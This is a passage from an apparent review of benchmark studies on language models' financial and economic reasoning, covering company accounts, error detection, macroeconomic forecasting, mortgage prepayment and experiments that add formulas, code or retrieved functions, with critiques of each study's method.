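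Zhao and colleagues also attribute the failures on two-statement questions to difficulty in matching periods and statements, and argue that running code avoids this. But a program given the wrong year's balance will still return the wrong ratio. The paper doesn't break down the errors by cause, so it is unclear how many were arithmetic. It also covers only one industry, and reports from the same company in consecutive years have much in common. Results might differ for banks, whose accounts are very different from a distiller's.

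### Reading figures without computing anything

*Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that involves no calculation. It uses excerpts from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, written in English, French or Greek. European reporting rules require companies to tag the numbers in their main financial statements with standard accounting labels. The models saw the excerpts without these tags, which served as the answer key. In one task, the researchers marked several figures and asked which of four labels they shared. In another, they gave the label and asked for every figure it applied to, including those for earlier periods.

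Eight general-purpose models chose the right label 97.3% to 99.4% of the time, but when they did, they still missed at least one of the label's figures in 26.6% to 41.9% of cases. A model can't calculate revenue growth if it finds this year's revenue but misses last year's, however good its arithmetic is.

The second task was harder than finding the inputs for one ratio, because a model had to pick out an average of about 8 figures from about 41, while return on equity needs three. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed at least one figure in 27.7% of cases with three to six to find, and in 46.3% of cases with seven or more. Qwen3.8-27B did worst, largely because it left answers unfinished, and 34% of its responses in this task were invalid. The commercial models were small, fast versions with reasoning switched off, so the same companies' best models would probably miss fewer figures.

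Some models also struggled to choose between similar lines. Qian and colleagues showed models four unlabeled excerpts and asked which one represented a different accounting concept. Guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.1%, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 35.6%. All three had scored above 97% when choosing from a list of labels.

Strong models can also pick the wrong period. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), agents used tools to fetch company data, and confusion over periods caused 29 of the 46 errors that Claude Opus made with reasoning on. *Fin-RATE* (2026) also counts wrong periods and wrong units separately, but it puts wrong formulas and wrong arithmetic in the same category, so its counts can't separate conceptual errors from arithmetic ones.

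### Full-length statements, with and without the formula

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, tested newer and stronger models. Their benchmark, FinIndices, came out in July 2026 and covers 829 Chinese companies. A question comes with complete financial statements, sometimes for several periods, averaging about 16,000 tokens. Some questions require one figure, and others require a table averaging nearly eight values, which earns credit only if every value is right. For some questions, the team removed a report needed for the calculation, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information.

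The models answered with the formula in the prompt and again without it. These are the scores of four leading models on the 640 questions that experts checked:

| Model | One figure, with formula | One figure, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
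| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

Removing the formula lowered these models' scores by 13 to 20 points on single figures and 27 to 39 points on tables. Tong and colleagues call this a "knowledge bottleneck" and conclude that models don't really know the standard formulas.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model without the formula also has to guess the convention. FinIndices assumes a 360-day year for turnover indicators, whereas the Cognitive Complexity Benchmark uses 365 days. A model that knows the method but picks the other convention will be 1.4% out and fail. Two of the paper's examples also define invested capital differently, one starting from the equity of the parent's shareholders and the other from all shareholders' equity. Other indicators have ambiguous names. "Net income from value changes", for instance, includes investment income and gains on currencies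 and hedging. One model used only the line for changes in fair value and got −0.245 million yuan instead of 2.89 million. The drop in scores therefore reflects both missing knowledge and unstated conventions, and the paper doesn't separate them.

Tong and colleagues also describe a "structural bottleneck", meaning that models reason worse when they have to fill in a table. The low table scores don't show this on their own, because one mistake makes the whole table count as wrong. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 64.9% chance of getting each indicator right without the formula, independently of the others, it would complete about 19% of typical tables, which have about four indicators, correctly. It completed 38.2%. This comparison is rough, because mistakes probably cluster in the same tables and the two sets of questions differ, but it doesn't suggest that tables made the reasoning worse. The paper's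 more direct evidence is a handful of cases in which Gemini calculated an indicator correctly for one company but incorrectly in a table for another.

Even with the formula, these models got more than a fifth of the single figures wrong. The formula doesn't show which lines of the accounts to use. To calculate one company's invested capital, a model had to leave out interest-free debts, but the balance sheet didn't label them as such. The company had 215 million yuan in notes payable, which in China are usually interest-free bills owed to suppliers. A model that mistook them for loans would get 1,369 million yuan instead of 1,154 million, which is 19% too high.

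Periods cause trouble too. Chinese interim reports give totals since January, so the figure for the twelve months to June 2025 is

first half of 2025 + all of 2024 − first half of 2024

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.3% with the formula on single-figure questions that combined this kind of calculation with accounting judgement. In another case, a model calculated return on assets by dividing by the closing balance instead of the average, and got 1.208% rather than 1.217%. That answer would pass with a 1% tolerance, but it failed because FinIndices requires an exact match.

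One of the published answers appears to be wrong. The task is to calculate a company's operating expenses over twelve months by adding its selling, administrative and financial expenses. These add up to 39.18 million yuan, but the answer key gives 36.06 million after unspecified "domain-specific netting adjustments", so a model that followed the formula would be marked wrong.

The paper also misdiagnoses an error. A model gave quarterly growth in gross profit as 202.25%, when the correct figure was 58.49%. Tong and colleagues say the model compared the quarter with nine months of the previous year, but that would normally make growth look smaller. The model probably used the line for operating profit instead, which grew by exactly 202.25% in the same quarter.

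Experts checked only the test questions. On tables with the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% in the test set but 26.6% in a smaller set that experts hadn't checked, which suggests that many of the automatically generated answers are wrong. The experts may also have missed some errors, so the true scores could be higher than those in the table. Tong and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which got nearly every bookkeeping question right in the study by Sugiura and colleagues.

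Training a model for finance didn't solve these problems. Fin-R1 got 10.9% of the single figures right when given the formula, and none of the tables. In Qian and colleagues' tests, four finance models were all worse at recognising accounting labels than the general models they were built from, although Fin-R1 was better than its base model at finding the matching figures. Tong and colleagues had more success training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini, which raised its score on single figures without the formula from 47.9% to 56.5%.

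### Finding errors in reports and statements

Companies could also use models to review accounts that people have prepared. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o inserted 4,123 errors into them, and experts removed unsuitable ones. *General knowledge errors* include impossible dates such as 30 February, *financial domain knowledge errors* include misused terms, and *financial reasoning errors* include wrong totals and statements that contradict a table elsewhere in the document.

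The scores combine two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a model's reported errors that are real, and recall (R) is the share of the real errors that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Flagging everything lowers precision, and flagging only the most obvious mistakes lowers recall.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score on the Chinese documents. Its F1 was 52.3% on general knowledge errors and 38.0% on financial reasoning errors. On wrong calculations, its F1 was below 10%, with a precision of 6% and a recall of 22%. Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents had an F1 of 57.9% on reasoning errors. They found fewer of these errors than GPT-4o (44% against 57%), but 85% of the errors they reported were real, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. The scoring overstates false alarms because a model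 also had to name the right type of error. For example, GPT-4o was marked down for flagging a wrong unit as a formatting error.

The team tested GPT-4o in May 2025. The only newer OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5, had an F1 of 53.4% on a separate set of 56 English documents. The team didn't test GPT-4o on those documents, so comparing the two models' scores doesn't show how much the models have improved. The benchmark also leaves out balance sheets and income statements.

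*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the financial statements of 43 large American companies. In some sets of statements, Panda changed one figure by 0.5% to 20%, then asked the models whether each set was consistent. The main comparison had 62 altered sets and 43 clean ones. In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean sets, which makes its warnings useless.

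The instructions probably caused many of these false alarms. They told the models to check that certain items added up to a subtotal, but the statements didn't show every item. For example, spending on buildings and equipment is only part of the cash that a company invests, because it may also buy other businesses. A model that assumes the list is complete makes a conceptual error and will find a discrepancy in sound accounts. Ordinary software had the same problem. A program with 15 reliable checks raised no false alarms and caught 52.8% of the errors across the full benchmark. When Panda added another 15 checks that used incomplete lists, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set of statements.

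One model caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, but some of the altered figures stood out because they had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79.0% and still raised no false alarms. Because there were only 43 sets of accounts without errors, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. At that rate, if one set of accounts in 50 contained an error, the model would raise about five false alarms for every error it found.

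## Macroeconomics, bonds and securitised investments

Macroeconomics deals with the output, prices, employment and interest rates of a whole economy. Many macroeconomic questions have no right answer that anyone could compute, unlike a ratio from company accounts, which has one once the definitions are fixed.

Suppose a government spends an extra 10 billion and households spend 80% of any extra income. In the simplest textbook model, each round of spending is 80% of the one before, so output rises by 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 billion. If a quarter of that household spending goes on imports, households spend only 60% of extra income on domestic goods, and output rises by 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25 billion. The textbook question has an answer only because it specifies the model; in a real economy, the central bank might also raise interest rates, or households might save more because they expect higher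 taxes.

Test designers therefore mostly avoid calculation. They ask about theory, the direction of a policy's effects, or published statistics, or they ask for forecasts. Forecasting needs separate treatment because a war or a drought can surprise even someone who understands the theory perfectly, while following the news can be enough to forecast next month's unemployment well, even with little theory.

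### Theory, and the direction of effects

FinForge gives no separate score for macroeconomics, and Yao and colleagues used only 116 economics questions. With so few questions, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. Its 6,406 knowledge questions draw on articles published between 1954 and 2025 in 82 academic journals in finance, economics, statistics and operations management. GPT-4o and human experts vetted the questions. The table gives the accuracy of the best model from each family. Most of these models are from 2025.

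| Model family | Finance | Economics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 82.1% | 87.8% | +5.6 |
| Claude | 81.8% | 85.8% | +4.0 |
| GPT | 80.4% | 83.0% | +2.6 |
| Grok | 76.6% | 83.0% | +6.5 |
| Qwen | 78.6% | 81.7% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek | 73.8% | 81.7% | +7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 70B | 70.1% | 80.0% | +9.9 |
| Llama | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.3 |

All eight models scored higher in economics than in finance. The economics scores are consistent with a set of 654 questions, and most of the finance scores with a set of 649, so any one model's gap could be due to chance if it is less than about four points. The eight results are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions, and the economics questions may be easier.

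The benchmark also has open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded. In economics, the model families averaged between 4.68 and 4.98 on what appears to be a five-point scale. Llama averaged 4.74, although it answered only 63% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4o graded too generously for these scores to show which models understand economics.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict the causal effects reported in published research. It uses 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four results: a positive effect, a negative effect, no statistically significant effect, or mixed effects. The model sees the cause, outcome and setting and has to predict the result. The setting matters because the same cause can have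 different effects. For example, the estimated effect of a minimum wage increase on employment can be positive or negative depending on regulation, enforcement and market conditions.

In the latest version, which includes models from 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on economics papers (83.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on finance papers (83.1%). The 12 commercial models averaged 73.4% in economics and 72.9% in finance. Models scored higher in economics than in finance on BizCompass, but this gap is nearly absent here, which suggests that it came from the choice of questions rather than the subject.

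Models did much worse when they also saw a related study with a different result. For example, a model might read that higher subsidies raised insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then have to predict the effect of subsidies on an American insurance exchange. The test has 415 pairs of related studies, and the results differ in 124 of them.

| What the 19 models saw | Accuracy where the studies agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
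|---|---|---|
| Only the study to be predicted | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated finding as well | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The related finding as well | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The models leaned towards the result of the related finding, whether or not it applied. This is a conceptual error that a model could easily make after looking up a study from another country. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was much less prone to it and got 80.6% of the disagreeing pairs right. Three economists who answered ten questions of each type also found these pairs hard. They scored 47.2%, against 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions, but the sample is tiny.

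Models did worst on studies that found no significant effect. Averaged across tasks, they identified these only 19% of the time, compared with 78% for positive effects. A flaw in the test may explain part of this. "Not statistically significant" can mean that an effect is zero or that the study was too small to detect it, so a model that answers "positive" may be correct about the real effect even though the paper didn't find one. The answer key is also imperfect, as economics professors approved 86.6% of the retained findings that they checked.

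Even so, the scores are far above those of earlier models. *EconNLI* (2024) tests whether models can infer causal links between economic events, and *EconLogicQA* (2024) tests whether they can put events in a logical order. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), GPT-4 beat random guessing on *EconNLI* but made frequent errors, especially when the link wasn't obvious, and reached only moderate accuracy on *EconLogicQA*.

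### Judging an economist's report

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) write regular reports on member countries, and other staff review how well these reports connect the financial sector to the wider economy. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) had several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, review such reports and compared the results with economists' reviews.

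On reports from 2024, the more advanced models gave the same answer as the economists to 76–81% of yes-or-no questions. The models and economists agreed on 71–75% of ratings, measured roughly by whether both considered the report good. The models' ratings were higher and varied less than the economists'. Agreement was lowest on open-ended questions.

A model that disagrees with the economists isn't necessarily wrong, because the answer key is itself a human judgement. The models' answers also varied when Ganum and Atashbar repeated the same request. Only 83% of the ratings matched, compared with 93% of the yes-or-no answers, so even a model with no systematic bias would be unlikely to match the economists much more often than that. The bias towards high ratings is more worrying, because reviews are meant to find the weak reports.

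### Remembering statistics and forecasting them

Testing forecasting on past data can mislead, because a model told to imagine that it is 2019 and predict inflation in 2020 may remember the answer. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board study, found that models recall some recent statistics precisely and older ones less well. They also blend the first published figure with later revisions. For example, if a statistics office first reports growth of 2.0% and later corrects it to 2.6%, a model may answer 2.3%, a figure that was never published.

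*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests models on 2,226 dated facts, 1,353 of them macroeconomic, and marks each answer against the figure published at the time. Only 1,340 of the facts count as evidence of knowledge, because the controls exclude cases such as figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's value.

Language models' memory of past events could explain some of their impressive results. Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2026), in *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, asked models to infer economic growth from hypothetical values of other economic variables. The difference in actual growth between positive and negative predictions was clearer for the models (a t-statistic of 2.59) than for two statistical methods (1.23 and 0.80). A t-statistic above about 2 is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance. But the data run from 1980 to early 2024,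 and a model may recognise a combination of interest rates and unemployment as, say, late 2008 and recall how the economy grew then.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared ChatGPT's "forecasts" of past US inflation with forecasts collected in real time, before anyone knew the outcome. The "forecasts" of past inflation were about as good as standard benchmarks, but the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

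Models with web search have done better. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025, which estimated 16 American indicators every hour in the weeks before each official release. The main evaluation covered figures for November 2025 to March 2026. The study compared the models' estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists.

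The score gives most weight to indicators that move the stock market. For each release, the team worked out how far share prices should have moved if the model's estimate was right and the consensus wrong, then compared this with the actual movement. With M for the model's total squared error and C for that of the consensus, the score is

(C − M) / (C + M)

A score of zero means a tie with the consensus. GPT-5 scored +0.004, meaning its squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, too small a difference to matter. The other three models did somewhat worse than the consensus. Inflation was again a weak point. Two inflation measures and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The models tended to beat the economists on industrial production and housing, where new data arrive during the month.

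A later trial, from July to August 2026, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a version in which one copy researched, another checked and a third coordinated. The lone model scored −0.080, equivalent to a squared error 17% above that of the consensus, and the three copies together scored +0.020. The lone model predicted large surprises and got their direction right only 38% of the time, while the three copies predicted much smaller ones and got the direction right 54% of the time. This advantage may not last, since two months contain few releases, and it seems to come more from more cautious predictions than from a better understanding of the economy.

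### How prepayment works

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. An ordinary bond has a fixed schedule of payments, so its price follows from the schedule and the current interest rate. Securitised investments are harder to value because their payments depend on the behaviour of many borrowers.

To create a *mortgage-backed security*, a lender pools mortgages and sells investors a claim on the borrowers' payments. In the simplest version, every investor gets the same share of whatever comes in. Other versions divide the claim into *tranches*, which give their investors different rights to the money. One tranche might receive all repayments of principal (the sum borrowed) until its investors are fully repaid, and the next would receive principal only after that.

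*Prepayment* is principal that borrowers repay ahead of schedule, usually because they have sold the house or taken out a cheaper loan. CFA Institute's *Mortgage-Backed Security (MBS) Instrument and Market Features*, part of its 2026 Level I curriculum, distinguishes the risk that principal is repaid sooner than expected from the risk that it is repaid later. If the first tranche is entitled to the first 40% of a pool's principal, and scheduled repayments are ignored, the tranche is repaid after about eight years when 6% of the remaining pool prepays each year, but after 17 months when 30% does.

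Investors usually quote prepayment as a yearly rate, and calculating a month's payments requires converting it. As Cbonds, a bond data provider, gives the formula,

monthly rate = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)^(1/12)

A yearly prepayment rate of 6% converts to a monthly rate of 1 − 0.94^(1/12), or about 0.514%. The monthly rate applies to the balance left after that month's scheduled principal, as eMBS's *Prepayments Help* describes. In a pool of 100 million with 100,000 of scheduled principal, 99.9 million could therefore prepay, and about 514,000 does.

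| Working | Prepaid in the month | Distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right formula, right balance | 513,787 | none |
| Scheduled principal not subtracted | 514,301 | +0.1% |
| 6% divided by 12 | 499,500 | −2.8% |
| 1.06^(1/12) − 1 used as the monthly rate | 486,268 | −5.4% |

All three wrong answers come from conceptual errors. Dividing by 12 is a natural mistake because it is correct for the interest rate on the loan in the first section, but a yearly prepayment rate measures the combined effect of 12 months. If 0.5% of the pool prepays each month, 5.84% prepays over the year rather than 6%, because each month's 0.5% applies to a smaller balance.

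A conceptual question on the same subject is how falling interest rates affect the price of a security that receives only the interest from a pool of mortgages. The price normally falls, although most bonds rise in price when rates fall. Borrowers refinance, and a mortgage that has been paid off produces no more interest. In its *Prepayment Monitoring Report* (2026), the US housing finance regulator, FHFA, likewise expects faster prepayment where borrowers' loan rates are high enough to make refinancing attractive.

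A rough calculation shows how strongly prepayment can affect the value of a loan pool's interest payments. Suppose the pool is 100 million, the interest is 6% a year, and a share c of the remaining pool prepays each year. Ignoring scheduled repayments and the end date of the loans, the interest payments are worth 6 / (y + c) million today, where y is the market interest rate. With y and c both at 6%, that is 50 million. If the market rate falls to 5% with c unchanged, the value rises to 54.5 million. If prepayment also jumps to 30%, the value drops to 17.1 million. A language model that applies the usual rule for bonds, that value rises when rates fall, would get the direction wrong even if its arithmetic were correct.

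The question still needs to state the rate the borrowers are paying. If they pay 3% and the market rate falls from 7% to 6%, hardly anyone will refinance, and the interest-only security will probably gain value. A question that omits the borrowers' rate is the kind of flawed item that the experts rejected in FinForge.

### What direct evidence exists

No published benchmark, including FinForge, appears to report a separate score for securitised products. Lin and colleagues' exam set includes 2,567 questions in the style of the FRM exams, which cover securitisation among many other subjects. *FinEval-KR* (2025) describes a question set drawn from a textbook on government bonds, interest rate swaps and credit default swaps (a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay). The derivatives textbook that Zhang and colleagues used also covers bond yields.

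Scores on fixed income, the exam subject that covers bonds, are a poor measure of how well models reason about securitised products. Yao and colleagues' CFA set has 202 fixed-income questions. If a tenth of them concerned securitised products, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 90% on the subject. Most of the rest would test bonds with fixed payment schedules, where the usual rule that prices fall as interest rates rise holds. Exam questions on prepayment also tend to supply the prepayment rate, whereas an investor has to predict it by forecasting interest rates and how borrowers will react to them. According to MSCI's *‘Ranking’ Prepayment Impact on Asset-Liability Management*, even modest changes in rates can greatly alter the payments on securities exposed to prepayment, and there was a wave of refinancing in late 2025.

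The closest research on real securities is *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), the first case study of language models checking whether securities qualify as collateral at the German central bank. Banks that borrow from a central bank have to provide collateral, and staff check each security's prospectus to see whether it is eligible. A prospectus can run to hundreds of pages, sometimes with German and English side by side, and the relevant evidence is scattered through it in dozens of wordings. The bank's earlier software needed many hand-labelled examples and failed on unfamiliar financial language or badly scanned text. The task mainly tests reading and applying eligibility rules, so success at it wouldn't show that a model can value a security.

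Other work concerns the loans that go into a pool. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on the checks that a lender makes before granting a mortgage. The best commercial model had an F1 of 80.8%, which rose to 83.6% with a method for calibrating the models' confidence. The models were also systematically biased towards treating people with non-English names as foreign. *Enhancing the Efficiency and Accuracy of Underlying Asset Reviews in Structured Finance* (2024) proposed using several cooperating models to review the assets behind securitised deals, but it dates from the GPT-4 period. Better checks on individual loans could reduce the number of bad loans in a pool, but a model could still misjudge how quickly the good ones will be repaid.

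## Controlled experiments: adding knowledge, adding code, removing facts

A benchmark score rarely shows why a model got a question wrong. To find out, some researchers ask the same question several times and change one thing each time. If a model fails on its own but succeeds when the prompt includes the formula, it probably lacked the formula or failed to apply it. If it succeeds only when a program does the calculation, the cause was probably arithmetic. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a hint often provides more help than the researchers intended.

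### Supplying the numbers and the formula

*FinEval-KR* comes from researchers at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. It starts with a small experiment on 200 handwritten questions that each need a single formula. Two models answered three versions of each question. The first contained only the question, the second added the variables and their values, and the third also included the formula. The researchers padded the prompts that lacked these hints with irrelevant information, so that prompt length alone couldn't explain a difference in results.

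| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.5% | 58.0% |
| Question and variables | 80.5% | 72.4% |
| Question, variables and formula | 92.5% | 85.9% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed 71 of the 200 questions on its own. Listing the variables reduced that number to 39, and adding the formula reduced it to 15. With both, the model only had to put the values into the formula and calculate. If the arithmetic was equally hard in all three versions of the questions, arithmetic errors can explain only about 15 of the original 71 failures.

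The team treats both hints as knowledge and concludes that missing knowledge is often the root cause of failure. That description suits the formula better than the variables. A list of variables mainly helps a model that has misread the question, and it can also settle something that the question left open. In the published sample item, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the start of 2022, and the investment is worth 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025. The question asks for the compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would turn one sum into the other over n years:

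(67,000 / 50,000)^(1/n) − 1

The answer key uses n = 3 and gives 10.24%. But the dates are about 3.26 years apart, which gives 9.4%. A model that counted the days would fail the plain question and pass once the prompt stated that n is 3. The 16-point gain from listing the variables therefore comes partly from correcting misreadings and partly from revealing assumptions hidden in the key, and we can't tell from one sample item how much each contributes.

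### Separating knowledge from reasoning

For its main test, the team used 9,782 questions in Chinese, which OpenAI's o1 wrote from nine finance textbooks. The method has three stages:

1. The model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a model judge finds the first wrong step and writes down the knowledge that the step required.
2. The model gets the question again, with that knowledge in the prompt.
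3. The judge compares the two attempts. If the new answer is right, or goes wrong only at a later step, the original failure counts as a gap in knowledge. If the model fails at the same step again, the failure counts as one of reasoning.

In one example, a model used a yearly rate of 6% to calculate monthly loan payments. The judge recorded the missing knowledge as "monthly payments require the monthly rate", which is 0.5% in this case. Finance experts reviewed the judge's work and found that it had attributed 93% of failures to the right cause.

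With N questions, C correct answers and K failures that the judge attributes to knowledge, the scores are

accuracy = C / N

reasoning score = C / (N − K)

knowledge score = 1 − (knowledge points involved in the K failures) / (all knowledge points in the test)

A knowledge point is a concept, rule or formula, and it counts once however many questions involve it.

The researchers found a strong correlation between the reasoning score and accuracy. They conclude that reasoning drives performance and that knowledge is no longer the main obstacle for the best models. But the correlation proves little, because accuracy is built into the reasoning score. Call accuracy a, and suppose that gaps in knowledge cause half of every model's failures. The reasoning score then becomes

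a / (1 − (1 − a)/2) = 2a / (1 + a)

This formula uses nothing except accuracy, yet it comes close to most of the published reasoning scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Published reasoning score | 2a / (1 + a) | Share of failures attributed to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.3% | 39.7% | 44.1% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 51% |
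| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and reasoning scores. It ranges from 40% to 55% across the study's 18 models, which date from 2023 to 2025, and is no lower for the most accurate models. By the team's own method, then, knowledge gaps account for about as large a share of failures in strong models as in weak ones.

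Even that share is uncertain, because the method has no control in which the model tries again without a hint. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between attempts, so some second attempts would have succeeded anyway, and the method counts those as gaps in knowledge. A hint that names the rule also points to the faulty step, so it can help a model that knew the rule but did not apply it.

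The paper also reports that even the best models are weak at applying knowledge. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 78.9% on applying and 89.3% on analysing. But these scores count failures at each kind of step without adjusting for how many such steps the questions contain. Nearly every calculation involves applying a formula, so this skill would look weak even if models were no more likely to fail at it than at other steps.

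### Letting a computer do the sums

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of code by running the same models on the same problems with chain of thought and with program of thought. They graded difficulty by the number of operations, lines and brackets in a correct program. The 1,000 easy problems average fewer than two operations, and the 238 hard ones average ten.

| Model | Hard: words | Hard: code | Easy: words | Easy: code |
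|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.1% | 89.1% | 88.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 83.6% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5% | 61.8% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

Adding code made little difference to most models on easy problems, but it cut GPT-4o's failures on hard ones from 82 to 39. We would expect this if code mainly removes arithmetic errors, since a long calculation offers more chances for error. The gain was much larger than Hiray and colleagues found on credit card questions, where the contract was the main source of difficulty.

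DeepSeek-R1 gained only two points on hard problems from writing code, probably because it already checked its arithmetic in words. With this checking, it used 742,000 tokens on the hard set, while GPT-4o reached almost the same score with 54,000 by writing code. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored nearly nine points lower on easy problems when it had to write code, so a model that programs badly can lose more accuracy than it gains from writing code.

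Because some models reason better than they program, the team also split the work between two of them. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the method, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned it into a program, ignoring R1's own figures. The pair scored 87.8% on the hard set. R1 alone scored 83.2% when it worked in words and 85.3% when it wrote its own code, so having Claude write the code instead added only about six correct answers.

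One of the repaired problems asks how much of a 30-year, $250,000 mortgage at 3.75% the borrower repays in the first 12 months. R1 used the right formula but got $4,634 instead of $4,597. The error is only 0.8%, so a test with a 1% tolerance would have accepted the answer. According to the team, the pairing corrected 91.7% of R1's calculation errors. The pairing offers little protection against a wrong method, because the programmer is told to follow the reasoner's steps exactly.

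These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The hard set leaves little room to distinguish between the leading models of 2026, because o1 already scored 89.1% on it.

### Supplying formulas from a library

To address wrong methods, Tang and colleagues built a library of 3,133 short programs, or functions. Each one calculates a single financial quantity and comes with a description of its inputs and limits. GPT-4o drafted them from articles on Investopedia, a financial reference site, and experts corrected them. The team then tested several ways of adding reference material to the prompt on the hard problems:

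| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o, writing code | DeepSeek-R1, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Ten passages from the articles | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Three functions whose descriptions best match the question | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Up to three functions, after a model writes the search query and vets the results | 91.6% | 87.0% |

The most careful method cut GPT-4o's failures from 40 to 20. Passages from the articles, which surround each formula with a lot of other text, slightly lowered both models' scores.

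A function can correct a wrong method, but it can also reveal which convention the answer key follows. In one problem, the task was to calculate how much value a fund manager added by choosing securities. R1 multiplied the fund's excess return over its benchmark in each asset class by the benchmark's weight in that class, and got a total of 4.0%. The retrieved function used the fund's own weights, which gave 5.6%, the answer in the key. Analysts use both definitions. Those who use the benchmark's weights report the remaining 1.6 percentage points separately, as an interaction between the manager's weights and choice of securities. R1's answer may therefore reflect the other convention rather than a gap in its financial knowledge. The same ambiguity affected the company accounts test by Tong and colleagues.

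A bigger problem is that the library and the test overlap. GPT-4o wrote 908 of the benchmark's problems from functions in the library, so a good search can find the exact function each of those problems came from. The paper's lead example, on a hedge fund's fees, has a matching function that takes the same five inputs and returns the answer. Someone with a real financial problem can't count on finding such a close match.

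### The same formulas on exam questions

Lin and colleagues tested whether the library also helps with questions not written from it. Their FinExam-10K, released in August 2026, contains 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of the CFA and FRM exams. Of these, 2,573 refer to a missing table or case study, leaving 7,625 complete questions. They applied Tang and colleagues' best retrieval methods to the same two models and counted how many answers changed.

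| Model and questions | Without functions | With functions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all | 79.75% | 79.43% | 505 | 538 |
| DeepSeek-R1, complete information | 90.64% | 90.32% | 199 | 223 |
| GPT-4o with code, all | 69.37% | 68.09% | 427 | 557 |
| GPT-4o with code, complete information | 80.60% | 79.42% | 200 | 290 |

The large gains on Tang and colleagues' problems disappeared. R1's small losses could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's are too large for that.

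Most exam questions don't need a formula from the library. In the GPT-4o run, the model that vetted the search results found nothing useful for 7,002 of the 10,198 questions. A second method looked for functions related to those the search had found and always gave GPT-4o three. With this method, the score fell from 72.1% to 71.0% on the 7,002 questions, but rose from 60.3% to 63.2% on questions where vetting had found exactly one useful function.

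Many of the answers probably changed because the model was guessing, not because the new prompt helped or hurt it. Questions with missing information make up a quarter of the test but about 60% of the answers that R1 changed. On those questions a model often has to guess, so almost any change to the prompt can lead it to pick another option.

The better a model is, the less retrieval can help. If a model has accuracy a, and retrieval repairs a share p of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, its score changes by

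p(1 − a) − h·a

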